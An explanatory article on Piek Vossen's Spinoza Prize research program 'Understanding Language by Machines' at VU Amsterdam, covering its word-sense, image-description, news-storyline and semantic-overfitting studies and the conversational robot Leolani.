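# Piek Vossen's Spinoza Prize program "Understanding Language by Machines"

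## The 2013 prize and the research plan

"Understanding Language by Machines" was a research program in computational linguistics, which studies language with computer models. The Dutch linguist Piek Vossen led it at VU Amsterdam from 2014 to 2019. His research group there, CLTL, said it aimed to develop computer models that assign language a "deeper meaning", close to human understanding, and can then read text automatically. The program started with word meanings, images and news reports, and later worked on a talking robot, Leolani. A follow-up project on the robot started in 2020.

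Vossen, born in 1960, earned his doctorate in computational lexicology, the study of dictionaries that computers can use. He became known for his work on wordnets, databases that group synonyms into sets, one per concept, and link the sets by meaning, recording for example that a mug is a kind of cup and that a handle is part of a mug. The Dutch IT magazine Computable (2013) credited him with interconnected wordnets in eight languages, made for the European Union. He later linked wordnets to ontologies, logical definitions of concepts from which a computer can draw inferences. According to his VU Amsterdam profile page, *prof. dr. PTJM Vossen*, he was chief technology officer of Irion Technologies from 2001 to 2009 and developed multilingual search and dialogue systems there.

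In 2013 the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO) awarded Vossen one of that year's three Spinoza Prizes, the highest scientific distinction in the country. Each laureate received 2.5 million euros for research, and Vossen's prize paid for the program under grant number SPI 30-673. Computable reported that his group's benchmark at the time was Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show Jeopardy! against human champions. In an interview about the prize, Vossen named ambiguity and uncertainty as one of the greatest challenges in his field. He said computers handle exact data well, but real language is full of errors and noise.

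The program built on two earlier projects. DutchSemCor produced a Dutch text collection of about 400,000 words, labeled with the meaning each word has in context. NewsReader, a European project still running in 2014, was building what Vossen called a "History Recorder", software that processes each day's news in four languages, extracts what happened, when, where and to whom, and compares the result with the news of yesterday, last month and last year.

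### A closed world of words

The plan was based on CLTL's view that language technology treated language as a closed world of relations between words. In a wordnet, for example, "mug" leads to "cup" and "cup" to "container", but no entry leads to an actual mug. Programs that learn from text by counting which words occur together also relate words only to other words. Yet words are highly ambiguous and vague, and people hardly notice because the social situation in which they talk makes the meaning clear.

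Suppose Sara comes into the kitchen and tells a housemate, "The cat probably broke the blue mug." Nobody in the kitchen considers that "mug" can also mean a face or that "broke" can mean out of money. The housemate understands her without effort, and that understanding involves four notions on which the whole program depends.

*Reference* is the relation between an expression and the thing, person or event in the world that it is about. "The blue mug" refers to one particular object, now in pieces, and "the cat" to the animal that lives in the house. *Identity* means sameness. If Tom, a third housemate, sends a message that his birthday present has vanished, the others have to realize that the present, the blue mug and the shards in the bin are the same thing. *Perspective* is a source's attitude to its own statements. Sara's "probably" marks a guess, and Tom may flatly deny that the cat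 did it. *Grounding* means connecting words to something other than words, in this case the sight of the shards, acquaintance with the cat and a shared memory of Tom's birthday. A dictionary helps with none of these, because it explains what a mug is but not which mug someone means.

The diagnosis was too sweeping as a description of the whole field in 2014. NewsReader itself already linked names in the news to entries in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and other groups had begun to connect nouns with photographs and brain scans. The diagnosis better fits the mainstream programs of the time, which mostly interpreted a text using only the text itself and some word lists.

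### The Chinese room

*Computational Lexicology & Terminology Lab*, an undated set of slides from CLTL, introduces the program with a reference to the "Chinese room dilemma", a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person compares the shapes of the characters and follows the rules to pass out other characters. The rules are so good that the people outside believe a native speaker is answering, but the person still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols by their form alone, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

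Critics have most often given what Searle called the systems reply, which holds that the person is only one part of a system, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rule book and characters. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rules and do all the work mentally. No larger system would then remain outside the person, who would still have no idea what the characters mean. Defenders of the reply say that one head would then contain two systems, and that the ignorance of the English-speaking one is no evidence about the other.

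Vossen's plan has more in common with a different answer, the robot reply, which proposes giving the computer cameras and limbs so that its symbols have causal ties to actual things. Searle thought this changed nothing, because the camera's signals would reach the room as more symbols. The program's subtitle on VU Amsterdam's profile page, "an escape from the world of language", could almost be read as an attempt to answer Searle, but the stated goal was to approximate human understanding, which does not require refuting him. Researchers can measure whether a machine picks out the right mug, though Searle's objection would stand even if it did so every time.

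### The four original projects

The first project, "The borders of ambiguity", deliberately stayed within the closed world. Doctoral researcher Marten Postma and postdoctoral researcher Ruben Izquierdo were to use DutchSemCor and very large volumes of text to study the three-way relation between word, concept and context. The Dutch word *bank*, for instance, can mean a sofa or a financial institution, and each meaning tends to occur in different contexts. They were to measure that variation, distinguish types of polysemy (one word with several meanings) and automatically collect new text for each combination of word, concept and context. The project aimed to produce a proper definition of the ambiguity problem and the best solution possible using text alone.

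The second project, "Word, concept, perception and brain", extended beyond text. Two doctoral researchers, Emiel van Miltenburg and Alessandro Lopopolo, were to study how a vocabulary divides up the world that people perceive. Dutch, for example, has separate words for a ski hut, a mountain hut and a turf hut, and many verbs for flinging and tumbling. CLTL planned to compare such words with images, sounds and brain activity. It considered sources including Tiny Images, a photo collection linked to the English WordNet, and Freesound, a sound archive that then had 1,389 recordings for "dog" and 7,846 for "water". The model for the brain research was a 2008 experiment in which Tom Mitchell and colleagues used statistics about nouns in text to predict the brain activity that the nouns evoke. CLTL hoped to link words and their meanings to patterns in perception and in the brain.

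Tommaso Caselli and Roser Morante, two postdoctoral researchers, staffed "Stories and world views as a key to understanding language". The premise was that people report changes in the world as a story with causes, motives, culprits and victims rather than as a bare list, and that their view of the world colors the plot. Caselli and Morante aimed to recover both the storyline and the view behind it from the news as NewsReader recorded it. One of the lab's examples is a Reuters report of March 2014 in which the German chancellor Angela Merkel says that American shale gas might help Europe diversify its energy. "Diversify" presupposes that the supply is not diverse now, and "might" keeps the claim tentative. A *Financial Times* report from 2006, about European governments' worries over Russian gas, covers an earlier episode of the same story.

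The fourth project, "A quantum model of text understanding", went to the doctoral researchers Minh Lê and Filip Ilievski. It treated interpretation as depending on the reader, rather than on the writer as in the third project. For example, a doctor and a patient can read the same brochure and interpret it differently.

### The "quantum model"

The name, a metaphor unrelated to quantum physics, refers to a way of processing text that keeps every possible interpretation open until the context determines which one applies.

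The lab was reacting against the pipeline, the usual design of language software at the time. A pipeline splits interpretation into small tasks and performs them in a fixed order. One module divides the text into words, the next reduces each word to its dictionary form ("broke" to "break"), and others work out the grammar, then the meanings, then the relations between the things mentioned. Each module passes its result to the next, and later modules cannot change it. The slides give error rates of 5 percent for words, 10 for dictionary forms, 25 for grammar, 40 for meaning and 40 for relations.

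If each figure is the stage's own error rate, and if the errors are independent of one another, the share of analyses that come through all five stages intact is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.23.

About 23 percent of analyses survive intact if each figure is a stage's own error rate and the errors are independent. The slides do not specify this reading. The figures could also be running totals, in which case 60 percent would survive, but then the last stage would add no errors of its own, which is hard to believe. Independence is doubtful too, since a convoluted sentence is likely to cause errors in several modules at once, and that overlap would leave more analyses intact. On the first reading, most of the loss comes from the modules for meaning and relations. Making them flawless would raise the 23 percent to 64, while flawless modules for words and dictionary forms would raise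 it only to 27.

A test of the lab's own software supports the same conclusion. In 2015 the group entered a competition in which programs had to list, in order of date, every event involving a given company or aircraft in a set of news articles. The system did badly, which *SPINOZA VU* (Caselli, Fokkens and colleagues, 2015) attributed mainly to errors passed along the pipeline. *When it's all piling up* (Caselli, Vossen and colleagues, 2015) revised that account by tracing each mistake in the timelines for Airbus, Boeing and two of their planes to the module responsible. Of 178 missing events, 39 were lost in detecting events, 36 in recognizing that two expressions named the same thing, and 23 in assigning the roles of who did what to whom. Wrong part-of-speech labels, a low-level mistake, spoiled the detection of an event in only eight cases. The system found and dated 15 of 108 events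 correctly.

The main problem was therefore weakness in the modules nearest to meaning, not small errors in the lower-level ones. In 20 cases, the system failed to connect a phrase like "the aircraft" to its antecedent, which required world knowledge, such as the fact that an Airbus A380 is an aircraft. This evidence comes from one system on one hard task, but it supports the diagnosis more directly than the compounded percentages do.

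Caselli and colleagues also describe how modules in a standard pipeline can contradict each other. One module may label the name "Ford" a person, a second may link it to the car company, and a third may give it the role of a vehicle. The pipeline cannot detect the conflict, and better modules alone would not fix this.

The quantum model was meant to deal with this. A sentence from *Commonsense Knowledge for Entity Disambiguation*, a 2016 talk by Ilievski, Vossen and others, can illustrate how: President Woodrow Wilson asks Ford to run for the Senate in Michigan in 1918. Working from the bottom up, the system would first collect and keep all candidates for "Ford": the company, a car, Henry Ford and Gerald Ford. It would then judge from the top down how well each candidate fits everything else. The company and the car are ruled out because they cannot run for the Senate. A program that relies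 on word associations might well choose Gerald Ford, who later became a politician from Michigan, but he was five years old in 1918, which leaves Henry Ford. The plan was to draw such facts from the Linked Open Data cloud, a network of public databases that refer to one another. The system would also take into account the reader's world view and the storyline so far, which is how a doctor and a patient could interpret the same brochure differently.

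Ten ambiguous words with three readings each yield 59,049 combinations, and a system that keeps them all open needs an efficient way to compare them. This is partly why pipelines are designed to choose a reading early. CLTL acknowledged that the approach called for new forms of representation, reasoning and decision-making, but had none to present at this stage. Lê later wrote a doctoral thesis on the problem, *Error propagation* (2021), which argues that a computer must learn to detect and repair its own errors and needs commonsense knowledge to do it.

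### How the plan changed

The second study later dropped brain activation. Its later VU Amsterdam project page, *Word, concept and the perception of images and sounds*, no longer mentions the brain in its title and lists van Miltenburg as the only researcher besides Vossen. The fourth project took the name "Context and Background Knowledge", after the two things that were supposed to decide between interpretations. Vossen also added a fifth project, on robots.

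The Reference Machine was meant to unite the projects. It was Vossen's name for a conceptual machine that maps language to the world as the machine perceives and remembers it. Given a sentence, it would link the words to particular things, people and events. In Sara's kitchen, it would need the senses of "mug" and "broke", a view of the shards, a memory of which mugs the house owned and who gave them to whom, and a record that Sara had accused the cat but was not sure. The first project dealt with word senses, the second with perception, the third with sources and their attitudes, and the fourth with background knowledge. A news article reaches a computer without its surroundings, so these four projects had to supply them piece by piece from databases, pictures and other texts. A robot shares a room with the speaker and can ask Sara which mug she means if it cannot tell.

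## 2014 to 2019: studies of word meaning, images, news stories and context

Between 2016 and 2018, the four projects that did not use a robot published the studies described here. The Spinoza Prize funded the 2018 study of word senses, the two main studies of image descriptions and the corpus of news storylines, according to their acknowledgements. Much of this work had the same difficulty with the long tail, the many meanings, names and events that each occur rarely in text.

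### Frequent and rare word senses

Word sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which meaning a word has in context. Researchers usually take the possible meanings from WordNet and compare a program's choices with those of human annotators. The scores can mislead, because most words have one dominant sense. In the English test set of Senseval-2, a 2001 competition, 66.8 percent of the words are used in their most frequent sense. A program that ignores the context and always picks that sense therefore gets two thirds of them right.

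Programs that learn from labeled text face the same imbalance in their training data. If "mug" means a cup in nineteen examples and a face in one, guessing "cup" is almost always right, and the single example shows little about the contexts in which the other sense occurs. To correct for this, Postma, Izquierdo and colleagues (2016), in *Addressing the MFS Bias in WSD Systems*, trained a second program to decide when the most frequent sense was the right choice, and used its decisions to revise the output of two existing systems. The systems improved on the less frequent senses without losing overall recall, the share of cases they got right.

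In "More is not always better", also from 2016, Postma, Izquierdo and Vossen studied the balance of senses in the training data. *A Deep Dive into Word Sense Disambiguation with LSTM* (Lê, Postma and colleagues, 2018) cites the 2016 paper's figures for a standard system called It Makes Sense, trained on SemCor, a collection with about 240,000 labeled words. When the correct sense was a less frequent one, the system found it in only 15 percent of cases. Adding a large amount of labeled text raised this to only 33 percent.

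The 2018 study tested a newer method, which Dayu Yuan and colleagues had published two years earlier without releasing their program or training text. The method uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word and retains information from earlier words. During training, the network learns to predict a word missing from a sentence. To do this, it converts the rest of the sentence into a context vector, a list of 512 numbers. Similar contexts yield similar vectors.

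The next step connects the vectors to senses. The program takes sentences in which annotators have marked the sense of a word, blanks out that word and averages the resulting context vectors. If "mug" means a cup in two sentences with context vectors *c*₁ and *c*₂, the vector for that sense is

*s* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂) / 2.

To find the sense of "mug" in Sara's sentence "The cat probably broke the blue mug", the program would blank out the word, compute a context vector from the rest of the sentence and choose the sense whose vector points in the most similar direction.

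Yuan and colleagues had used 100 billion words of raw text. Lê and colleagues used 1.8 billion words of news, less than 2 percent of that amount, and training still took four months. Their version scored 72.0 percent on Senseval-2, close to the original's 73.6, although the two teams may have treated some test items differently. They then separated the easy cases from the hard ones:

| Test set | Share of words with their most frequent sense | Recall on those words | Recall on all other words |
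|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 | 66.8% | 88% | 41% |
| SemEval-2013 | 63.0% | 84% | 33% |

On SemEval-2013, the network found more than twice as many of the less frequent senses as It Makes Sense had with the same labeled text. It still missed most of them, partly because SemCor has no example for more than 30 percent of the senses that the program should have considered. If no annotator has labeled a sentence in which "mug" means a face, the program has no vector for that sense and cannot choose it. For 17 to 19 percent of the test words, the correct sense had no example. Adding a million automatically labeled examples still left more than 30 percent of the candidate senses without one.

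Raw text was easier to obtain, but each further gain required exponentially more of it. Lê and colleagues extrapolated that a score of 80 percent would take about a trillion words, which was discouraging in 2018, though large language models now train on more. By 2022 systems built on such pretrained networks had matched estimated human scores on the standard tests, but closer analysis still found elementary mistakes. General-purpose language models can now choose a dictionary sense without special training. The 2018 scores therefore apply to an older generation of programs. But senses are unevenly distributed in language itself, so a program can still have a good average score and do poorly on rare senses.

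### Seeing and describing

A program that connects the word "mug" with the pixels of a mug still depends on language, because it learns the connection from captions. People who write captions do more than report what they see.

Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, examined a collection of over 30,000 photographs that researchers commonly used to train programs to describe images. Paid online workers had written five descriptions of each photo. The makers of an earlier, smaller version had assumed that people who know nothing about a photo's background will describe only what is visible. One photo shows a blond young woman and a bald man with crossed arms, looking at each other. Only one of the five workers described just what is visible. The others described a boss scolding a worker, a manager discussing job performance, a boss criticizing a "hot" blond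 girl, and employees of the Sonic restaurant chain talking about work.

Van Miltenburg called such additions unwarranted inferences and sorted them into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relation and occupation or status. Describers call people in a gym spectators at a game, an adult with children a parent, and a man in a workshop a graphic designer. These guesses are often reasonable, but they come from the describer's knowledge of the world, and a program that learns from them may also assume that the man in a picture is the boss.

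Stereotypes also affect which visible facts people mention. Of the 697 photos whose descriptions contain the word "baby", van Miltenburg counted 504 with a white baby, 66 with an Asian baby and 36 with a black baby. Describers mentioned skin color or ethnicity for about 1 percent of the white babies, 5 percent of the Asian babies and 11 percent of the black babies. They apparently treated white as the default. The contrast is large, but the last two percentages represent only seven photos in total.

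*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) extended the comparison to Dutch and German descriptions, which showed the same kinds of ethnic marking and unwarranted inference. It also suggests that these patterns may come partly from the way researchers set up the task rather than from prejudice. Workers may lose their pay if a description is rejected as too general, so they look for something worth mentioning.

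Negations show most clearly that descriptions go beyond what is visible in an image. In one Flickr30K description, a boy eats pie "without utensils". The describer expected utensils, noticed that they were absent and thought this worth reporting. The 2017 study found 11 such explicit negations in the Dutch descriptions and 20 in the German ones. In the terms of Vossen's program, a description has a perspective even when its writer seems only to list objects. In *Pragmatic descriptions of perceptual stimuli*, Van Miltenburg (2017) argued that automatic systems took no account of such factors.

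Van Miltenburg did not want to remove every stereotype from the data. Expecting a man helps a listener work out who is meant by "baseball player", because speakers often don't mention what is usual. The same expectation does harm when a program describing an image assigns people roles that the image does not support. He proposed that models learn two separate layers, one for what is visible and one for how it compares with everyday expectations.

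In *Measuring the Diversity of Automatic Image Descriptions*, Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018) compared the descriptions that nine systems from 2016 and 2017 produced for the same set of photographs, MS COCO. The systems used between 598 and 2,611 different words, while people used about 9,200, at one description per image. Many of the systems copied a sentence from their training data about half the time, whereas 95 percent of the human descriptions were new.

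The two systems with the largest vocabularies had trained against a second network that tried to tell their sentences from human ones. This helped mainly with common words. The best system produced only about 20 percent of the words that people used for the test photos and that it could have learned from the training data. None of the nine systems ever produced "elderly" or "toast", although each word occurred more than 200 times in the training descriptions. They also never produced "n't" or "thrown", which refers to something that happened before the photo. But when all five people describing an image used the same word, the systems used it too in 65 to 80 percent of cases.

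The study did not measure quality, and a larger vocabulary does not make a description correct. But its figures suggest how the standard scores could hide the problem. Those scores reward overlap with human reference sentences, and a generic sentence is likely to share words with at least one of them. One of the two most varied systems had the lowest overlap of all.

Van Miltenburg followed this up at Tilburg University with *How do image description systems describe people?* (2020), which sorted the words that can modify a noun for a person into 40 categories, such as height, mood and hair color. The most varied of the same nine systems used words from 13 categories. The systems mentioned hair color only for women, and the only ethnicity they mentioned was Asian. The human captions were skewed in a similar way. Van Miltenburg called the statistics preliminary because one person had made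 the categories and the software could not distinguish the meaning of "small" in "small child" from its meaning in "small crowd".

Multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, now write whole paragraphs about a photograph and answer questions about it. The vocabulary counts are weak evidence about these newer models. But the question of what a description adds to the visible facts applies to any model that learns from human captions.

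### From events to storylines

News reports pose a similar problem because they leave many of the connections between events unstated. In *The Event StoryLine Corpus*, Caselli and Vossen (2017) built a collection of 258 English news articles to test whether programs can recover those connections. The articles cover 22 topics, mostly disasters, shootings, killings and trials, and contain 7,275 mentions of events.

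Two expert annotators linked pairs of events whenever one explained the other. The links cover not only strict causes but also events that make another possible or form part of it. Each link is labeled either "rising action", for an event that leads up to another, or "falling action", for a consequence or an expected outcome. One sentence in the corpus reports that an earthquake killed 14 people and left others trapped in collapsed buildings. The annotators linked the earthquake to the killing, the trapping and the collapse, and the collapse to the trapping.

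Linking the earthquake to the collapse, and the collapse to people being trapped, did not automatically link the earthquake to the trapping. Annotators had to judge that link separately, and it holds because the earthquake answers the question of why people were trapped. An event that happened before the collapse did not necessarily explain it.

The annotators marked 2,265 explanatory links but only 117 explicit causal relations, those signaled by a word such as "because" or "sparking", so readers evidently infer most of the connections themselves. An article may call the same earthquake a "quake" in one sentence and a "disaster" in another, and a link that holds for one mention also holds for the other. When Caselli and Vossen extended the links to all mentions of the same event within an article, the total rose to 5,519.

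They then tried three simple methods on 16 of the topics. They gave each method the correct events, dates and identities, so it only had to find the links. The first method linked every eligible pair in the order of the text. It found 99 percent of the true links, but only 16 percent of its proposals were correct. The second linked pairs of words that are strongly associated in a large collection of text, such as "quake" and "tsunami". The third also required both events to have the same date. This raised the share of correct proposals to 23 percent, but the method found only 9 percent of the true links.

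F1 combines both percentages into a score from 0 to 1. The method that linked everything scored highest, at 0.265, while the two based on word association scored 0.137 and 0.121. This kind of word association was therefore a poor guide to explanation. Caselli and Vossen meant these methods as a starting point for others, so other systems of 2017 might have done better.

The annotators often disagreed about which events to link. On a sample of four topics, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.72 for a shooting and 0.48 for a prison escape. Some stories may allow more than one plot, in which case a program scored against a single answer key would lose points for a defensible reading.

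The corpus covers only half of what the third project had planned. Its links leave out verbs of reporting and thinking, so they capture the plot but not the source's view of it. The group studied perspectives separately, partly through GRaSP, a data model that stores each claim with its source and the source's attitude. VU Amsterdam's *Language technology sheds new light on social debates* describes a "perspective web" in which a computer compares the available opinions and information, so that no single source dominates. Vossen's team collected information about vaccinations and their side effects as material for this work.

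### Semantic overfitting and the long tail

The fourth project began with the texts that researchers used to test programs. A program overfits when it learns the quirks of its data and then fails on different data. In *Semantic overfitting*, Ilievski, Postma and Vossen (2016) argued that a whole field could overfit if its test sets covered only a small, popular part of the world at one point in time. The paper doesn't acknowledge a grant, but Ilievski and Postma were both doctoral researchers in the program.

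What words refer to can shift even when the language hardly changes. "Mobile" once usually meant a hanging decoration and now usually means a phone. "Ronaldo" used to refer mostly to the Brazilian striker and later to the Portuguese one. In each case both readings remain possible, and a reader has to know when a text appeared to judge which is more likely, but a test set from a single period doesn't test this ability.

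Ilievski and colleagues examined 13 English datasets for five tasks, including word sense disambiguation, linking names to database entries and recognizing when two expressions mean the same event. One of their measures is the normalized entropy of an expression's meanings,

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + … + *pₙ* log₂ *pₙ*) / log₂ *n*,

where *n* is the number of meanings and each *p* is the share of occurrences with that meaning. The result is 0 if a word always has the same meaning and 1 if all its meanings are equally common. If "horse" refers to the chess piece 80 times and to the animal 20 times, *H* is 0.72.

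The averages for real test sets were far lower, at 0.10 to 0.14 for word senses and 0.04 to 0.05 for names. In the word-sense sets, an expression had 1.10 to 1.25 different meanings on average, and 74 to 80 percent of the meanings WordNet lists for the words never occurred. Only the datasets on the identity of events were much more ambiguous, and some of them were designed to be.

Part of this comes from the small size of the test sets. A word that occurs once can have only one meaning there, so a short text will look unambiguous on this measure. Ilievski and colleagues acknowledged that averages blur such differences. Their evidence on fame does not have this weakness. For ambiguous names in two datasets, they compared how often people viewed each candidate's Wikipedia page in the month the text appeared. On average, the correct candidate got just over half of the views, so a program could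 do well by choosing whoever was famous that month.

This strategy fails for most people, objects and events. DBpedia lists only a few people called Ronaldo, and the blue mug in Sara's kitchen has no entry anywhere. There are also hardly any registers of events apart from the texts that mention them. Ilievski and colleagues therefore proposed a test in which a program answers questions about small, little-known events, using documents chosen to confuse it about names, wording, times and places. *Moving away from semantic overfitting in disambiguation datasets* (Postma, Ilievski and colleagues, 2016) developed the proposal. Postma, Ilievski and Vossen then turned it into a public competition, SemEval-2018 Task 5, "Counting Events and Participants in the Long Tail".

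An invented example shows why questions of this type are difficult. A program is asked how many people gunmen wounded in Springfield, Illinois, in May 2016, and it has four articles. The first reports that a gunman wounded two brothers outside a bar. The second, a week later, reports an arrest for "the attack that put two men in hospital". The third covers a shooting in Springfield, Missouri, that wounded one person, and the fourth covers a separate shooting in Springfield, Illinois, that also wounded one.

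A program that matches "Springfield" and adds up the victims gets six, but the correct answer is three. Before counting, the program must work out which city each article refers to and discard the third article. It must also recognize that the attack and the shooting outside the bar are the same event, and that the two men are the brothers, although the second article never mentions a gun. Choosing the most frequent sense or the most famous candidate does not help, because nobody involved is famous.

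### What became of the "quantum model"

None of the publications discussed here describes a program that keeps every interpretation open until it can use the context to choose between them. Ilievski and colleagues used the sentence about Ford and the Senate to present the problem. The work on semantic overfitting produced measures and a competition that can expose poor interpretation, but not a program that interprets well.

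Judging by these publications, the group did not build the "quantum model" as planned. The closest they came to a working component was a network that Lê, one of the two researchers hired for the model, tested with Postma. It uses the whole sentence to compare all the candidate senses for which it has examples. But it handles each word separately and immediately picks one sense, so it cannot revise the sense of "mug" after interpreting "broke". It would also interpret a brochure the same way for a doctor and a patient.

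## 2017 to 2019: the robot Leolani

In 2017 Vossen's group started working with a Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels that SoftBank Robotics sold for greeting and informing customers. The group named the robot Leolani, a name they translated from Hawaiian as "voice of an angel". According to Computable (2018), students developed the robot within one academic year, working one day a week.

Vossen's interest in such machines began earlier. In VU Amsterdam's *NWO Spinoza Prize winner Piek Vossen*, he said that researchers were studying how computers interpret facial expressions, tone of voice, word choice and context, and that at some point it would become possible "to put all the pieces together". In November 2014 he gave a lecture on robots and language in Eindhoven. According to the announcement, Studium Generale Eindhoven's *Robot talk* (2014), robots are taking on more human tasks, so computers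 need to assign deeper meaning to language, which requires research into perception, the brain, culture and context. The four original projects also covered these topics, but without a robot.

Vossen told Computable in September 2018 that the robot research had three themes: identity, reference and perspective. He said that only the situation determines what words refer to. A conversation in a room provides much of this information that a news article leaves out. Vossen gave the example of a speaker who has a friend called Ronaldo. Software that relies on frequency would take the friend for a footballer, but a robot could learn about him from the speaker.

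Vossen did not think better speech or image recognition would be enough. He said IT specialists underestimate how complex social interaction with a robot is because they see rapid progress on separate tasks. The robot could label about a hundred kinds of objects, but it might still mistake someone's coffee mug for a mobile phone. A person then had to tell it what the object was and who owned it, and the robot was supposed to use both facts at their next meeting.

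### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute to others beliefs, goals and perceptions that may differ from one's own or be false. Psychologists test it by telling children a story in which, for example, Sara puts a mug in the cupboard and leaves the kitchen, and Tom moves it to the dishwasher. They then ask where Sara will look for the mug. Most three-year-olds say the dishwasher, where the mug is. From the age of about four or five, most children say the cupboard, distinguishing where the mug is from where Sara thinks it is.

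In his 2001 doctoral thesis at MIT, Brian Scassellati applied theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, to humanoid robots. Following the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, he divided this ability into simpler ones: detecting objects, telling moving ones, which may be alive, from still ones, finding eyes and the direction of their gaze, and checking whether the robot and a person are looking at the same thing. He built basic visual and motor functions for these tasks. *Leolani* (Vossen, Baez and colleagues, 2018) started from his work. It used existing software for sight and hearing and added conversation and a lasting memory, neither of which Scassellati had addressed.

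Vossen and his colleagues believed they were the first to extend Scassellati's work into an explicit model of theory of mind for robots. That claim is too broad, because twelve years earlier Hamilton (2006) had reported for the American broadcaster NPR on Ripley, a robot from Deb Roy's group at MIT. Ripley could compute how the scene looked from the speaker's position and so interpret "my left" correctly, which Roy called a rudimentary theory of other minds. Leolani's new ability was to record what people said and keep each statement even when someone else said the opposite.

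### One claim, three attitudes

Leolani's memory is a triple store, a database that records each fact as a subject, predicate and object. If someone says on 12 May 2018 that Bram is laughing, the store represents the event with the triples (laugh, has actor, Bram) and (laugh, has time, 12 May 2018).

These triples do not show who made the claim. If Selene denies that Bram is laughing, a store containing only triples cannot record her denial. GRaSP solves this by separating the claim from the occasions on which people make it. The claim gets its own identifier, and each utterance of it becomes a separate "mention", linked to the claim, the speaker, the conversation and the exact characters in the transcript. Another record, attached to the mention, holds the speaker's attitude: whether they confirm or deny the claim, how certain they are and what emotion they express.

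Vossen and colleagues illustrate this with members of their own team. Lenka tells the robot that Bram is laughing, but she is surprised and not sure. Selene denies it. Lenka then agrees with Selene. The store now contains a single claim, "Bram is laughing", and three attitudes to it:

| Source | Position on the claim | Certainty | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenka, first statement | confirms | uncertain | surprise |
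| Selene | denies | certain | none recorded |
| Lenka, second statement | denies | certain | none recorded |

The software doesn't overwrite any of them, so a query can retrieve what Lenka thinks now, what she thought earlier and who disagreed with her. Camera data fit the same format. If the robot recognizes Bram's face and other software classifies his expression as sad, the store can record this as the robot's own perspective.

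The example shows the data format better than it shows what the robot could detect in speech. The software looked for certainty and emotion in the text, but the words "Bram is laughing" express neither doubt nor surprise. In *A communicative robot to learn about us and the world*, Vossen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues (2019) describe a later version that still estimated certainty and emotion roughly from a simple lexicon, with verbs such as "think" and "like" and words such as "never". They planned to detect hesitation in the voice. To process Lenka's "Yes, you are right", the software would also have to work out what Selene was right about, and the 2018 paper gives no method for that.

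### From microphone to reply

The software has four layers. In one 2018 dialogue, Lenka stands in front of the robot and says, "Bram likes romantic movies."

The signal processing layer turns sound and images into data. One component detects that someone is speaking, Google's speech recognition converts the sound into text, and the face recognition software OpenFace identifies Lenka. Other components detect eye contact and label the objects in view. The robot detects objects continuously but stores only those that people refer to.

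Next, the conversation flow layer determines what the robot should do, using a standard scheme that describes an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions. The beliefs are what the other layers have sensed, interpreted and stored. The desires are built-in aims, such as collecting personal information and resolving contradictions. An intention is the next action, which the software selects from a fixed list that includes looking for someone to talk to, greeting a known person and conversing. Lenka is already talking, so the robot listens and replies.

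The natural language layer first determines whether Lenka's sentence is a question or a statement. Hand-written rules then identify the subject, predicate and object, here "Bram", "likes" and "romantic movies". In the 2019 version, a grammar of the most typical English sentence patterns produces a tree, and a second component assigns the roles based on word order, part of speech and, if necessary, the type of thing a word stands for. The layer also extracts negation, certainty and emotion.

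The knowledge representation layer then stores the triple with Lenka as its source. If she had asked a question, the software would have translated it into a query to the store. This layer can also consult public sources such as DBpedia. The natural language layer uses another set of rules to turn the resulting triples into English, and the robot replies that Lenka told it Bram likes romantic movies.

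### Gaps, conflicts and a rabbit

Leolani can start an exchange itself, because certain states of its memory trigger a question, whereas many dialogue systems of the time responded only when a user addressed them. The team wrote an ontology called "Nice to meet You", which lists what one can know about a person, such as name, place of origin, occupation and interests. A missing value can trigger a question. For example, when the camera detects an unknown woman, the robot asks her name and stores "Selene". It then finds no place of origin for her, so it asks where she is from, and she says Mexico. The software searches for other friends from Mexico and finds none, so the robot announces that it now knows one person from there.

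A conflict arises when a query returns more answers than the software expects. After Lenka has left, Bram arrives and says he likes science fiction movies. The software stores this, queries what Bram likes and gets two answers instead of one. The robot says it is surprised and reports both statements without choosing between them, naming Lenka as the source of the first and Bram of the second.

Bram can like both kinds of film, so the conflict exists only because the software treated the question as having a single answer. Vossen and colleagues distinguish values that exclude each other from values that can coexist, and their examples from 2019 are sounder. For example, Karla cannot have been born in both France and Japan.

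The robot is less careful with its own perceptions. In another dialogue, it detects a cat through object recognition and tells Bram, who says the animal is a rabbit. The software changes the label to "rabbit" and uses it whenever the object reappears, even if the recognition software gives "cat" a higher score. When Selene comes in and asks whether the robot has ever seen a cat, it says no.

Corrections like Bram's are valuable because people easily spot the mistakes that image recognition makes. But the software accepts his correction without checking it. In the example of Bram's laughter, the store kept every version and its source, whereas here the new label replaces the old one. The robot doesn't tell Selene that it first detected a cat and that Bram disagreed. If Bram had been joking, the robot would have passed on his joke as its own observation. At the start of the paper, Vossen and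 colleagues ask whether a robot should trust an injured child's judgment or its own perception. In the rabbit dialogue, the robot accepts the human's judgment, but no criterion is given for doing so.

### How much theory of mind?

Bram also asks the robot where Lenka is from. It answers that Lenka says she is from Serbia, and Bram asks whether it believes her. The software looks up the attitudes attached to her statement and finds neither uncertainty nor denial, so the robot answers that it believes her.

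"Believe" means only that the store records no doubt. The software would therefore believe a confident lie that nobody had contradicted. This is a reasonable default, and people often treat what strangers say about themselves the same way. But the software does not account for what Lenka could know or why she might mislead.

In the story of the mug, if Sara had told the robot that the mug was in the cupboard, and Tom had told it that he had moved it to the dishwasher, the store would hold both statements with their sources. The robot could then report where Sara said the mug was, which is close to the right answer. If Sara had left without a word, the store would contain nothing about her belief. To infer it, the robot would need a rule that people who are out of the room do not learn what happens there. The 2018 paper describes no such rule and no false-belief test. It defines theory of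 mind to include other people's goals and perceptions as well as their beliefs, but the store mainly covers beliefs, and only those that someone has stated.

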